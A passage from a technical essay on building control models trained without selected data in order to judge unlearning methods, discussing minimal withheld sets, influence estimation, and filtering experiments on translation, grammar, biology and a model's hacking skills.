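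Withholding a set could also lower the score by damaging a more general ability, since a model that can't read English will fail any biology exam in English. Requiring S to be small gives some protection, because a developer would have to remove most of the corpus to prevent a model from learning English. A second condition, that the control keeps its scores on general tests, would still be sensible.

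The harder problem is that there may be more than one smallest set. Suppose a corpus has three texts about one cake. Text a is a complete recipe. Text b lists only the ingredients, and text c explains how to mix and bake them without naming them. A model can learn to make the cake from a alone, or from b and c together.

| Texts withheld | Texts left | Does the model learn the recipe? |
|---|---|---|
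| None | a, b, c | Yes |
| a | b, c | Yes |
| b | a, c | Yes |
| c | a, b | Yes |
| b and c | a | Yes |
| a and b | c | No |
| a and c | b | No |
| All three | None | No |

Both {a, b} and {a, c} are as small as possible, and the definition doesn't favor either. The resulting controls differ, because one has learned the baking method and the other the ingredients. Withholding any single text has no effect, so a developer who tested the texts one at a time would conclude that none mattered.

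*Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Wu, Yadav and colleagues, 2024) describes the same structure in facts that a trained model should forget. In one example, the target is the invented fact that Camila Flores's child is Wyatt Ross. If a model forgets this but retains the facts that Wyatt's father is Xavier Ross and that Camila's husband is Xavier Ross, anyone who extracts those two facts can work out the target. If only these three facts are considered, the model must forget the target and either one of the other two to prevent this.

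Wu and colleagues call a set of forgotten facts minimal if forgetting the whole set prevents the model from deducing the target, but forgetting only part of it does not. A minimal set isn't always the smallest one. Suppose a skill can be learned only from b and c together or from b and d together. Withholding b blocks both routes, and so does withholding c and d. Both {b} and {c, d} are minimal because neither contains anything unnecessary, but {b} is smaller.

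To find out how often a fact has more than one minimal set, Wu and colleagues invented 100 people with 400 family relationships and wrote 48 rules for deducing one relationship from others. Their search starts with the target fact and finds every combination of facts that implies it. It removes one fact at random from each combination, then does the same for the removed facts, since the model could otherwise deduce them again. Finally, it puts the removed facts back one at a time and leaves each one in unless it makes the target deducible again. They repeated the search with different random choices and found between 6 and 17 minimal sets for more than half of the facts.

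This search works well for logic but would be much harder with training text. A computer can quickly check whether one fact follows from others, but checking whether a model learns a skill from a corpus takes a training run. In logic, adding a fact also never invalidates a deduction. So if no single withheld fact can safely be restored, no group of them can either, and it is enough to test them one at a time.

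Training does not guarantee this, because texts compete for a model's capacity, as they did in Gu and colleagues' experiments with biographies. Restoring one text to the corpus might therefore raise the score while restoring two lowers it. A stronger model might also infer withheld facts from the remaining text, in which case the withheld set S would have to be larger.

Because there can be many minimal sets, Wu and colleagues had to decide which one to use in judging an unlearning method. They compare the facts the model forgot, U, with every minimal set M they found, and use the best match:

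recall = the largest value of |U ∩ M| ÷ |M|.

This avoids penalising a method that forgets the target by a different route than the researchers had in mind. Wu and colleagues tested four unlearning methods on four language models this way. The methods could remove the target fact itself, but they either left it deducible or also removed more than 20% of the unrelated facts. Comparing the unlearned model with a single never-exposed control can penalise a method for taking a different route. A model that has lost a and c will differ from a control trained without a and b, although neither can make the cake.

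### Estimating influence

The most direct way to measure a document's effect is to train one model with it and one without it. Doing this for each of the 410 million pretraining documents in O'Brien and colleagues' corpus would take 410 million extra training runs, and would still miss effects like those in the cake example. Researchers in data attribution, the study of how training examples affect a model's behaviour, therefore look for estimates that need less compute.

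One approach uses influence functions, a method from statistics. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae et al., 2023) applied them to language models with up to 52 billion weights. The method assumes that training has reached a point where no small change to the weights would lower the average training loss. Removing one training text moves that point slightly, and the method estimates how far it moves and how this affects the capability.

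Let L(x) be the model's loss on text x, and let f be its loss on the correct answers to a set of questions about the target. Then

change in f from removing x ≈ (1/n) × ∇f · H⁻¹ ∇L(x).

The gradient ∇L(x) measures how the loss on x responds to a small change in each weight, and ∇f measures the same for the loss on the questions. The Hessian H measures how sharply the average training loss curves in each direction. Multiplying by its inverse amplifies changes in directions where that loss curves little. A positive result means that removing x would raise the loss on the questions, so x was probably helping the model answer them.

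The formula takes a lot of memory and computation to evaluate. H has a row and a column for every weight, so for a model with 6.9 billion weights it has about 48 billion billion entries, far too many to store. Grosse and colleagues replaced H with an approximation that splits it into manageable blocks. The method also needs a gradient for each text, and computing these for the whole corpus takes roughly as much computation as training on it once.

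To save computation, Grosse and colleagues sometimes scored only texts that shared distinctive words with the model output they wanted to explain. This shortcut makes sense for explaining an output, but it would work poorly for choosing what to withhold because, like a keyword list, it would miss text that lacks the expected words.

Grosse and colleagues found that influence was usually spread over many texts. In larger models, the most influential texts also tended to share themes or ideas with the output more than wording. If dangerous abilities follow the same pattern, a set chosen by effect could be large and could include text that few people would think to label. Rathi and Radford cite the same study for the finding that influence also varies a lot between tokens in a single document, which was one of their reasons for filtering tokens.

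Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022) took a different approach in *Datamodels*. They trained hundreds of thousands of small image classifiers, each on a random part of the training set, and recorded how each one classified a given picture. They then fitted a linear formula that predicts the result from which training images were included:

predicted score = θ₀ + the sum of θᵢ over every included example i.

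Each θᵢ estimates how much example i contributes, averaged over many different subsets. Ilyas and colleagues also used the formula to look for a small group of images whose removal would make a classifier misclassify a particular picture, and checked each group by retraining without it. This is close to the smallest-set definition, with classifying a single picture correctly as the capability. They often needed to remove only a small fraction of the training set. But they could do so many training runs only because the classifiers were tiny, and nobody could train a large language model even a thousand times for this purpose.

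### Why effects don't add up

Developers would like to estimate the effect of each text, rank the texts and withhold those with the largest effects. In the cake example, withholding any one of the three texts changes nothing, so their individual effects add up to zero, but withholding all three removes the skill completely.

The sum of individual effects can also be too large, rather than too small as with redundant texts, when texts depend on each other. Suppose a is missing from the corpus, so that the model needs both b and c. Withholding either one removes the skill, so their individual effects add up to twice the effect of withholding both.

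Redundancy is probably the more serious problem for dangerous knowledge. Suppose a hazardous fact appears in 5,000 documents and a model learns it well from 1,000. Withholding one document, or even 3,000, has almost no effect, but withholding 4,990 would probably keep the model from learning the fact. A method that scores the documents one at a time could therefore rate all of them as unimportant.

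A linear formula fitted to random subsets does better, because some of the subsets lack the redundant texts. Suppose someone trains a model on each of the eight possible subsets of the three cake texts, and gives it a score of 1 if it learns the recipe and 0 if it doesn't. The best linear fit is

predicted score = 0.75a + 0.25b + 0.25c,

where each letter is 1 if the text is included and 0 if it isn't. The formula correctly ranks the complete recipe as the most important text. But it predicts a score of 0.5 after a is withheld, when the true score is 1, and 0.25 after a and b are withheld, when the true score is 0. No linear formula can express "a, or else b and c together".

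The errors matter less if the estimates are used only for ranking. *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects* (Koh, Ang and colleagues, 2019) compared estimated effects with the results of retraining for various groups of examples. The two were strongly correlated, although the estimated sizes were often far off. The models were much simpler than language models, and the paper showed that the correlation need not hold in general.

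More recent methods have reduced other sources of error. *MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) calculates how the final result responds to each training example by working backwards through the whole training run, instead of approximating from the finished weights. Its predictions matched retraining much better than earlier ones did, particularly when only a small share of the data was removed. The method is still linear, though, so it can't fully capture the interaction between texts that contain the same fact. Researchers usually test such methods by removing random subsets, which rarely contain every copy of a fact, whereas a withheld set is supposed to contain all of them.

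A workable procedure would be to rank the texts by estimated influence, withhold the top group, train a new model and test it, then repeat with a larger group if the score is still too high. Rathi and Radford suggest filtering by attribution as future work. The procedure must start with a model that already has the capability, since influence on the capability can't be measured in a model that lacks it. The ranking may also be specific to that model. If larger models draw on more abstractly related text, a list made with a small model could miss much of the text a large one learns from.

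### Translation

Where attribution takes too much compute, researchers can guess which text produces a skill, remove that text and train a model on the rest. Translation is a useful case because language models learned to translate before their developers deliberately gave them translation examples. In *Searching for Needles in a Haystack*, Briakou, Cherry and Foster (2023) looked for the source of this ability in the training data of PaLM, a Google large language model.

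"Searching for Needles in a Haystack" found that about 1.4% of PaLM's training examples contained text in two languages. A smaller share contained translations, such as a sentence in French followed by the same sentence in English. There were more than 30 million translated pairs, covering at least 44 languages. Nobody had put them there on purpose, and a search for documents about translation would have missed most of them, because they were in documents about other things, such as bilingual hotel websites.

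Briakou and colleagues then trained smaller models with and without the bilingual text. Removing it made the models considerably worse at translation, but the effect was weaker in the larger one. The larger model may have made better use of text in each language separately, or of bilingual text that the search had missed.

*The Role of Mixed-Language Documents for Multilingual Large Language Model Pretraining* (2026), which distinguishes between kinds of bilingual text, compares models trained from scratch on an ordinary web corpus with models trained on the same corpus without its mixed-language documents. These documents made up only about 2% of the corpus, but removing them more than halved the models' BLEU scores, which measure how closely a translation matches a human one. Scores on general reasoning and on answering questions across languages hardly changed.

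The researchers then restored the parallel text, in which the same content appears in both languages. It made up about a seventh of the mixed-language documents, and restoring it brought translation performance back to roughly nine-tenths of its original level. Most of the other documents switched between languages without translating anything, and restoring those helped very little.

A developer who wanted a control model that couldn't translate would therefore gain little by withholding every bilingual page instead of only the parallel text. Although the experiment tested a few broad categories instead of scoring each document, it found a set much closer to the smallest one needed. But models trained without any bilingual pages could still translate to some extent.

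### Grammar

Experiments on grammar are even better for finding out what survives, because researchers can define a grammatical construction precisely and search for every example. Misra and Mahowald (2024), in *Language Models Learn Rare Phenomena from Less Rare Phenomena*, studied phrases such as "a beautiful five days". English speakers accept this phrase even though "a" normally goes with a singular noun, but they reject variants such as "a five beautiful days".

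Misra and Mahowald trained small language models on a corpus of about 100 million words. They removed every sentence in which they found the construction and trained new models on the rest. Those models did worse than the ones trained on the full corpus, but they still preferred the correct form to the scrambled versions more often than chance.

The models had evidently learned part of the pattern from something else. Misra and Mahowald suspected related phrases such as "a few days", which also combine "a" with a plural noun. When they also removed related constructions, the models learned the target construction less well. As in the cake example, models trained on this real corpus could learn the skill from direct examples or from a combination of more common phrases.

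Patil, Jumelet and colleagues (2024) applied the same idea to many constructions in *Filtered Corpus Training (FiCT) Shows that Language Models can Generalize from Indirect Evidence*. One of their filters removed sentences in which a prepositional phrase modifies the subject, as in "the keys to the cabinet are on the table". They then tested whether models trained on the remaining text made the verb agree with "keys" rather than "cabinet". Both transformers (the design behind current language models) and LSTMs (an older design) did surprisingly well on constructions that the filters had removed, presumably because they had learned agreement from simpler sentences.

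Later work found that both routes contribute. *Both Direct and Indirect Evidence Contribute to Dative Alternation Preferences in Language Models* (Yao, Misra and colleagues, 2025) studied the choice between "gave her the book" and "gave the book to her". English speakers tend to put short phrases before long ones, and people before things. Models trained without evidence for these preferences in sentences about giving still showed them, but more weakly. The models could learn the preference for short phrases from word order in other sentences.

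The models were small, and the tests only measured which of two sentences a model assigned a higher probability. Grammar is also unusually regular, so other sentences contain much evidence about any one construction. A model couldn't infer an arbitrary fact, such as the name of a virus's receptor, in the same way. The results are more relevant to skills, because a model may have much of a skill without having trained on a single direct example. Removing the obvious examples is therefore not enough when building a control for a skill, and the developer also needs to test what the trained model can do.

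### Hacking and ordinary code

Computer hacking is a dangerous skill that depends heavily on a useful one. In October 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot AI tried to reduce this hacking skill in an open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, by removing training data. The *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as a post-trained version of Kimi K3, meaning that Moonshot continued training an existing model. Much of the new training was reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and a program adjusts the weights to make successful behaviour more likely.

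As this training increased, the model became steadily better at finding and exploiting software flaws. According to Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, Moonshot traced the improvement to security-related material in the general data used for mid-training, a stage between pretraining and the final training, and to a group of security tasks used in reinforcement learning. Moonshot removed security data from both stages but kept general coding tasks.

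Moonshot then compared the released model with a version trained without these removals. The test used recently disclosed flaws in real software, including the Linux kernel. The model received the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and had three attempts to make the program run code of the attacker's choosing. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the results:

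| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro without the removals | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro as released | 81% |

Removing the security data doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. But the released model still gained 47.7 percentage points over Kimi K3, compared with 57.2 for the version trained without the removals, so the removals prevented only about a sixth of the improvement.

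General coding practice is the most likely source of the rest. The model has to read unfamiliar code, run programs, work out why an attempt failed and try again, and ordinary software work gives it practice in all of these. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) reports tests by Artificial Analysis that fit this explanation. Between Kimi K3 and the released K3.1 Pro, scores rose from 13% to 67% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a general test of coding agents, and from 58% to 95% on CyberGym-E2E-AA, a security test. Artificial Analysis didn't test the version without the removals, so these scores don't show how much the removals lowered performance.

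Alternatively, the filter may have missed a lot of security material, or the extra training may have helped the model use security knowledge that Kimi K3 already had. Moonshot could distinguish between these explanations by publishing how much it removed and labelling a sample of what it kept. It could also train a third version with the security data but much less general coding practice.

Kimi K3.1 Pro is not a never-exposed control, because it inherited whatever Kimi K3 had learned about security, and Kimi K3 could already solve a third of the tasks. Moonshot wasn't trying to build a control. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026) quotes the company as aiming not to release open weights that "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". This target is defined by effect and sets c by what the strongest existing models can do, so a model that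 solves 81% of the tasks can meet it. A control would need a much lower c. To keep K3.1 Pro's score down to even Kimi K3's level, Moonshot would probably have had to withhold much of the general coding practice that made K3.1 Pro worth releasing.

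## What benign knowledge is lost, and what replaces the withheld data

Moonshot had a commercial reason to keep the general coding practice, because its customers want a model that can program. Every developer who filters data as a safeguard faces a similar trade-off, since the released model should lack the dangerous capability but stay useful for everything else. If the filter also removes some of the model's knowledge of virology, the developer can decide whether the added safety justifies that loss.

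A control model that was never exposed to the withheld data needs to differ from the tested model only in the target capability. If the control also lacks general virology knowledge, a gap between the two models' scores could come from either difference. The control doesn't need to be useful for anything else, since researchers only compare other models with it.

### How lost virology can spoil a comparison

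Suppose a test has 100 four-option questions about dangerous virology. A model can work out 40 of them from general virology, and the other 60 require facts that are part of the target capability. Suppose also that models get 80% of questions right when they have the necessary knowledge and 25% when they guess.

| Model | General virology | Target facts | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | All | All | 80 |
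| Narrow control | All | None | 47 |
| Broad control | None | None | 25 |
| Unlearned model A | All | None | 47 |
| Unlearned model B | None | Two-thirds | 47 |

Model A has lost exactly what its developers wanted it to lose. It matches the narrow control but scores 22 points above the broad one. A researcher who had only the broad control would conclude that A still had dangerous knowledge, although all 22 points come from general virology.

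Model B still knows two-thirds of the target facts, but the unlearning method has destroyed its general knowledge of virology. Its score on the target test equals the narrow control's, so a researcher might wrongly conclude that the unlearning had worked. A separate test of harmless virology would reveal the mistake, because B would score 25% and the narrow control 80%. Researchers therefore need to compare the two models on adjacent benign knowledge before interpreting a difference or match in their target scores.

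Training one more model could help separate the two effects. Llama's labels suggest that the keyword list used by O'Brien and colleagues removed about eight harmless web pages for every page on the target topic. Researchers could leave out those harmless pages but keep the target ones, and any fall in the model's WMDP score would then have to come from losing harmless text. This would require another full pretraining run.

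### The trade-off in Anthropic's experiments

Chen and colleagues measured how much benign knowledge models lost at different thresholds of their weapons filter. They plotted each filtered model's score on WMDP questions against its score on a test of benign knowledge, with one point for each threshold. To compare filters, they used MMLU's chemistry and biology questions as the benign test, because an overly aggressive filter mostly damaged knowledge of those subjects.

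Both axes show performance relative to a model trained on unfiltered data. For multiple-choice questions with four options,

relative score = (accuracy with filtering − 25%) ÷ (accuracy without filtering − 25%).

A relative score of 1 means that filtering changed nothing, and 0 means that the filtered model does no better than random guessing. At the threshold that Chen and colleagues chose, 0.939, WMDP accuracy was 30.8%, compared with 33.7% without filtering. The relative score is

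(30.8 − 25) ÷ (33.7 − 25) = 5.8 ÷ 8.7 ≈ 0.67.

The filter therefore removed 2.9 percentage points of accuracy, which is a third of the accuracy above chance and matches the reported 33% reduction. Each accuracy has a reported margin of ±0.4 points. If these margins are independent standard errors, the 33% reduction has a standard error of about 6 percentage points.

The calculation also assumes that a model with no relevant knowledge would score 25%, although shortcuts such as choosing the longest answer can raise that score. If such a model could reach 28% this way, the same two accuracies would mean a 51% reduction. The baseline matters little to a developer who only wants to know whether the filter helped, but it matters more for a control because it changes the estimate of how much knowledge is left.

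At a filtering threshold of 0.939, scores did not drop significantly on any test of harmless abilities. The tests covered general MMLU questions, chemistry and biology, mathematics, prose and code. The mathematics results were noisier, and filtering appeared to hurt at some thresholds and help at others.

A threshold of 0.939 is sensible for a safeguard, since it adds some safety with no measurable loss of benign knowledge. It is a poor choice for a control, because the model keeps about two-thirds of its above-chance accuracy on the target. A stricter threshold could remove more of that accuracy, but it would eventually also reduce the model's knowledge of chemistry and biology, and the control would then differ from the tested model in a second way. To improve this trade-off, the developer needs a scorer that separates the target from chemistry and biology more cleanly, or a smaller unit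 of removal, such as single tokens.

### Small losses on general tests

O'Brien and colleagues' unfiltered model scored 44.92% on MMLU, and their model with the strong filter scored 43.21%. The difference of 1.71 points may not be entirely due to filtering. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, also reports scores from before the annealing stage on *deep-ignorance-unfiltered*, a page documenting the released models.

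| Filter | MMLU before annealing | MMLU after annealing |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.80% | 44.92% |
| Strong (keyword list in both stages) | 43.46% | 43.21% |
| Weak (classifier added in annealing) | 43.46% | 44.82% |
| Classifier in both stages | 41.04% | 43.91% |

Before annealing, the model trained on data filtered with the keyword list alone scored slightly higher than the one trained on unfiltered data. The model whose filter included the classifier scored lowest, although that filter removes less text. If lost knowledge explained these scores, the keyword-only model would have scored lowest, so differences of one or two points may be due mostly to chance in training.

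Lost biology knowledge is also unlikely to explain the 1.71-point difference, because biology makes up so little of the test. O'Brien and colleagues classify four of MMLU's 57 topics as biological: virology, medical genetics, high-school biology, and college biology. If all topics counted equally, scores on these four would have to fall by about 24 points on average to account for the whole difference.

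Scores varied even more on LAMBADA, another general test, in which a model predicts the last word of a passage. The unfiltered model scored 47.08%, the strongly filtered one 47.29% and the weakly filtered one 54.05%. There is no obvious reason a biology filter would improve this skill by seven points.

In their blog post, O'Brien and colleagues argue that identical settings let them make causal claims about filtering. That is convincing for the drop in average WMDP accuracy, which was between 8.7 and 9.8 points in all four filtered models. Small benign losses are harder to attribute to the filter, because a control will differ a little from the filtered model even if filtering causes no benign loss. To learn how large a difference to expect, researchers would need to train each version several times with different random starting weights.

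### Biology and the gap around virology

O'Brien and colleagues also split MMLU to look for losses close to the target. One part contains the 53 topics outside the biological group, and the other contains only high-school and college biology. They published the results as a bar chart without printed values and concluded that there was no apparent net loss in abilities outside biology. Other researchers can rerun the biology questions on the released models and report exact scores.

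Neither part includes virology or medical genetics, because both overlap heavily with WMDP-Bio. Excluding them makes sense, since a test of harmless knowledge shouldn't penalise a filter for removing the material it targets. But general virology is also the harmless subject that this filter is most likely to damage, and it caused the trouble in the invented example. A control would require writing virology questions that don't touch on the target capability and testing both models on them.

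Rathi and Radford found a clearer pattern with medicine as the target. They fine-tuned their largest models on multiple-choice questions and tested them on three benign parts of MMLU: biology, other scientific and technical subjects, and everything else. Token filtering slightly lowered the biology scores and had no noticeable effect on the other two groups. The filtered models also did about as well as the unfiltered one on Alpaca, a set of everyday requests, after medical questions were removed from it.

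Some benign knowledge close to the target may unavoidably be lost even if the filter makes no mistakes. Shilov and colleagues trained models with 254 million weights on the English Wikipedia, with biology as the target. One of their filters removed only the articles that Wikipedia's topic classifier labelled as biology. The resulting model still had a higher loss than one trained on the unfiltered data when tested on articles about medicine, chemistry and the environment, although none of those articles had been filtered out. They had expected this, since biology articles presumably help a model predict text in neighbouring fields.

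Withholding a subject also weakens knowledge that depends on it, which makes it hard to build a control that differs in only one respect. If a model understands some medicine because it has learned biology, a model that never learned biology will be worse at medicine too. Researchers can avoid damage from badly chosen text, but they can't avoid this loss.

### What the benchmarks would not notice

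O'Brien and colleagues used a keyword list that removed roughly 30 million harmless documents from the pretraining text, judging by Llama's labels. They warn that removing so much could affect a model in unpredictable ways that standard benchmarks don't cover.

General knowledge about the pandemic is one likely loss. Non-technical articles about the economic and social effects of COVID were a common kind of false positive in the samples they read. A control model trained on the filtered text might therefore know unusually little about 2020 and 2021, including the pandemic's effects on sport, travel and oil prices. MMLU would hardly test this because it dates from 2020. If researchers then compared the control with another model on public health questions, they could mistake its ignorance of the news for a lack of scientific knowledge.

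Benchmarks also can't detect the removal of material that the unfiltered model never learned. A score of 44.92% on four-option questions means the model knows only about a quarter of the answers, after allowing for guesses. A filter could remove most of the advanced immunology from the corpus without lowering the score of a model that was too small to learn it. The same filter might lower a larger model's score noticeably.

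Another experiment by O'Brien and colleagues better tests whether their filtered models can still follow biological text. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of papers related to the target. The filtered models did little better than chance without the abstracts, but almost as well as the unfiltered model when the relevant abstract was in the prompt. This suggests that the filtered models kept enough vocabulary and background to read a virology abstract. But the questions were meant to be trivial for a non-expert with the abstract at hand, so the test depends more on reading comprehension than on knowledge of virology.

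A more direct check would be to sample a few hundred harmless documents that the filter removed, write questions about them, and test both the control and an unfiltered model. The difference in scores would estimate how much benign knowledge was lost in the subjects where the filter made mistakes.

### What the control trains on instead

The control's benign knowledge also depends on the replacement data, R in the notation A(D without S, plus R). Shilov and colleagues used no replacement data in their Spanish experiment. The filtered model made one pass through the remaining stories, so it trained for less time than the unfiltered model. The experiment therefore shows what would have happened if the Spanish stories had never existed and nothing had replaced them.

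The filtered and unfiltered Wikipedia models trained for the same number of steps. Biology made up 3.7% of the tokens, so removing it gave the filtered model about 3.8% more training on every other subject. Its loss on articles about culture, geography and history was lower than the unfiltered model's. This comparison tests what would have happened if the developer had spent the same amount of computation on other subjects. The filtered model, which serves as the control, is therefore slightly better at history than the unfiltered model, rather than worse.

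O'Brien and colleagues did much the same in pretraining, where the keyword list removed 8.42% of the documents. If the removed documents were of average length, the filtered models trained about 9% more on each remaining subject.

Chen and colleagues instead replaced the withheld examples with others from a larger initial pool. Their comparison tests the effect of applying the filter during data collection. This is realistic for a company with more text than it can use, and it avoids training repeatedly on the same documents. But the filtered model may learn facts from the replacement documents, which the unfiltered model never received. The two training sets may also contain different amounts of text, despite having the same number of examples, if the flagged documents are longer or shorter than average.

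For the annealing stage of the weakly filtered model, O'Brien and colleagues replaced the removed documents with others that the keyword list had flagged but the classifier had cleared. They wanted to keep the share of scientific text about the same, so that they could test the effect of training on about as much science, but only the harmless kind.

These methods can leave a control with quite different amounts of benign knowledge. In another invented example, a corpus of 1,000 documents contains 50 on the target, 150 on harmless biology and 800 on other subjects. A filter removes all 50 target documents and, by mistake, 50 on harmless biology.

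| Training data | Target | Harmless biology | Other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 50 | 150 | 800 |
| Control with no replacement | 0 | 100 | 800 |
| Control with longer training or a larger pool | 0 | 111 | 889 |
| Control refilled with cleared biology | 0 | 200 | 800 |

In the third row, a repeated document is counted each time the model trains on it. The ordinary model trains on 150 documents of harmless biology, and none of these controls matches that amount. The last control gets more because harmless biology replaces both the target text and the harmless documents the filter removed by mistake. To match the ordinary model, the developer would have to add 50 harmless biology documents and 50 on other subjects.

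For a control, this last option seems best because it makes the adjacent benign knowledge as similar as the developer can manage. The developer would need to label a sample of the withheld set to estimate how many of the removed documents were harmless. The replacements also need careful checking, because documents that the keyword list flagged and the classifier cleared are close to the target and will include the dangerous ones the classifier missed. O'Brien and colleagues' weakly filtered model scored within half a point of the strongly filtered one, averaged over the two versions of WMDP-Bio, so there is no clear sign that refilling did much harm in their case.

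### Target text in later training

Developers continue to train a model after pretraining, and the new text in each later stage can include material that was withheld earlier. This can be useful when the filtering is a safeguard. Rathi and Radford suggest that a company could release a filtered model to the public and train the withheld material back into a version for trusted users. They think this would be fairly efficient for the developer, because filtering has most of its effect early in training. But if later training accidentally exposed a control model to the withheld material, researchers would be comparing other models with one that had seen it.

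Annealing is worth checking because developers often use it to add scientific text. In EleutherAI's published scores, the four filtered models gained between 0.4 and 1.9 points during annealing, averaged across the two versions of WMDP-Bio, and the unfiltered model gained 2.5. Practice with test-style questions is a more likely cause of the filtered models' gains than target text that slipped through the filter. About 17% of the annealing text came from Flan, a collection of instruction-following exercises, many of them multiple-choice. The unfiltered model gained 4.7 points on the multiple-choice version of WMDP-Bio but only 0.3 on the cloze version, which lists no options.

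The strength of the annealing filter doesn't explain the gains either. If leftover target text were responsible, models with the stricter filter should have gained less. Models pretrained with the keyword list alone did gain less under the stricter filter (0.4 points) than under the looser one (0.9). But models pretrained with both the list and the classifier gained more under the stricter filter (1.9 points) than under the looser one (1.4).

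Instruction data can still contain text about the target, often under an unrelated label. For example, O'Brien and colleagues' filter removed from Flan an exercise in summarising a document about an Ebola epidemic. A developer who selected instruction data by task would have classed it as summarisation and might never have checked the subject.

Text written by another language model is a less obvious source of dangerous knowledge. The annealing mixture included 20,000 documents from Camel Bio, a set of biology problems with answers written by GPT-4. Most of the removed Camel documents that O'Brien and colleagues examined contained biology related to the target. Answers from a model trained on unfiltered text can therefore introduce dangerous knowledge into the training data, even if developers carefully filter every web page. The same could happen with conversations that a capable model writes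 for training a chat assistant.

O'Brien and colleagues also tried using such text to suppress knowledge. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite the target papers with false information, and mixed the results into the annealing data of filtered models. One version was supposed to look plausible to non-experts, and the other replaced the content with garbled high-school cell biology. They expected the false documents to lower WMDP-Bio scores further, but training on them raised the scores more often than it lowered them. They suspect that the documents made the models familiar enough with biological language to exploit shortcuts in the test. Some true statements may also have survived, since they had told Claude to leave common knowledge unchanged in the first version. Either way, false text about the target is poor replacement data for a control.

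Later training may restore an ability even if the new data contains none of the target material. *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models*, from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, describes a test of Evo 2, a DNA model whose developers had excluded many viruses from its training data. After brief further training on related viruses, the model became much better at predicting sequences of a type that the developers had withheld. Maiwald and colleagues' protein model likewise regained part of a skill from non-viral measurements. Controls on the later training of a biological model may therefore need to cover more than the withheld organisms.

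Language models may be less likely to regain a withheld capability from related text when the target consists of specific facts, because that text often doesn't state them. Training O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models on ordinary Wikipedia text didn't restore the missing knowledge, and even training them on about 300 million tokens from the target papers didn't raise their scores to the unfiltered model's level.

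A model regains general fluency in a subject more easily. Shilov and colleagues' model trained without biology articles needed about 85 million tokens of biology to match the unfiltered model's loss on that subject, fewer than the roughly 137 million the filter had withheld. A few stray documents in the instruction data are unlikely to undo a filter completely, but they could teach a control model any fact they repeat often enough.

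Developers can reduce the risk by applying the same scorer to the data for every stage and testing the control after each stage. For most models, EleutherAI has released 101 saved versions from pretraining and 11 from annealing, so other researchers can look for where a score starts to rise. If the tested model is a chat assistant, its control also needs chat training, with the target text replaced. The developers then have to choose replacement data again, for a much smaller dataset in which each document has more influence.

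## How different boundaries produce different controls

A researcher who compares an unlearned model with two controls may reach a different conclusion from each, either because the controls were trained on different text or because training and testing involve chance. Experiments with biology as the target include examples of both.

### Two boundaries around biology

In their Wikipedia experiment, Shilov and colleagues drew two boundaries around the same target. They assigned each article to whichever of 64 topics Wikipedia's classifier scored highest. Their weak filter, the narrow boundary, withheld only the biology articles. Their strict filter, the broad boundary, also withheld articles on medicine and health, chemistry, and the environment, the subjects most likely to contain some biology.

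The table compares the two controls by the estimated computation an unfiltered model would need to predict each kind of article equally well. Each estimate is a share of the computation used to train the full unfiltered model, and is based on losses averaged over three training runs.

| Test articles | Narrow control | Broad control |
|---|---|---|
| Biology | 5% | 4% |
| Medicine, chemistry and environment | 93% | 33% |
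| Culture, geography and history | 110% | 115% |

The two controls are almost equally weak at biology. Both have 254 million weights, but they predict biology articles only about as well as unfiltered models with 57 and 51 million. They differ much more on the neighbouring subjects, where the broad control does only as well as an unfiltered model trained with a third of the computation. Withholding the extra subjects reduced performance on biology only slightly further, but reduced it a lot on medicine, chemistry and environmental science.

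That makes the narrow boundary look better, but the test uses the same classifier to define biology. Because each article gets only one topic, an article on a dangerous virus may count as medicine. The narrow control would then leave it in the training data, and the biology test would omit it. For someone worried about engineered epidemics, the controls could differ by much more than the gap between 5% and 4%.

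Shilov and colleagues found similar trends when they repeated the experiment with military articles as the target, and history, biography and transport as the related subjects.

The paper's own method, selective gradient masking, provides a third model to compare with the two controls. After the weights reserved for biology were deleted, the model predicted biology about as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1% of the computation, and neighbouring subjects about as well as one trained with 62%. A researcher who compared that 62% with the narrow control's 93% would conclude that the method had badly damaged harmless knowledge, while one who compared it with the broad control's 33% would conclude that it had left a good deal of target knowledge in place. Either conclusion is reasonable, depending on whether medicine and chemistry count as part of the target.

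The choice of control made almost no difference in another test. Shilov and colleagues fine-tuned each model on a mixture of biology and other articles, and counted the biology tokens it needed to match the unfiltered model's biology loss. The narrow control needed 85 million and the broad control 92 million, a difference of 25 training steps out of about 350. Another model had been treated with RMU (Representation Misdirection for Unlearning), a method that scrambles a finished model's internal activity on target text. That model needed only 13 million. Comparing it with either control would lead a researcher to conclude that RMU had suppressed the model's knowledge of biology without removing most of it.

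### Four filters and two tests

O'Brien and colleagues compared boundaries that were much closer together. Their strong and weak filters differ only in annealing, where the weak one adds a classifier to the keyword list. The other two filters also use the classifier in pretraining. The table gives each model's accuracy on the multiple-choice and cloze versions of WMDP-Bio.

| Pretraining filter | Annealing filter | Multiple choice | Cloze |
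|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 42.97% | 36.34% |
| List (strong filter) | List | 35.37% | 24.44% |
| List (weak filter) | List and classifier | 33.99% | 26.77% |
| List and classifier | List and classifier | 35.25% | 25.74% |
| List and classifier | List | 36.75% | 25.19% |

The model with the weak filter scores lower than the one with the strong filter on the multiple-choice test, which would suggest that the weak filter removed more knowledge. But it scores higher on the cloze test.

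Before looking for an explanation, it helps to know how much the scores would vary with a different set of questions of the same kind. For a model that answers a share p of n questions correctly, the standard error is

√(p(1 − p) ÷ n).

The multiple-choice test has 868 questions and the cloze test has 1,076, so the standard error of a filtered model's score is about 1.6 percentage points on the multiple-choice test and 1.3 on the cloze test. The standard error of the gap between two models' scores is the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors.

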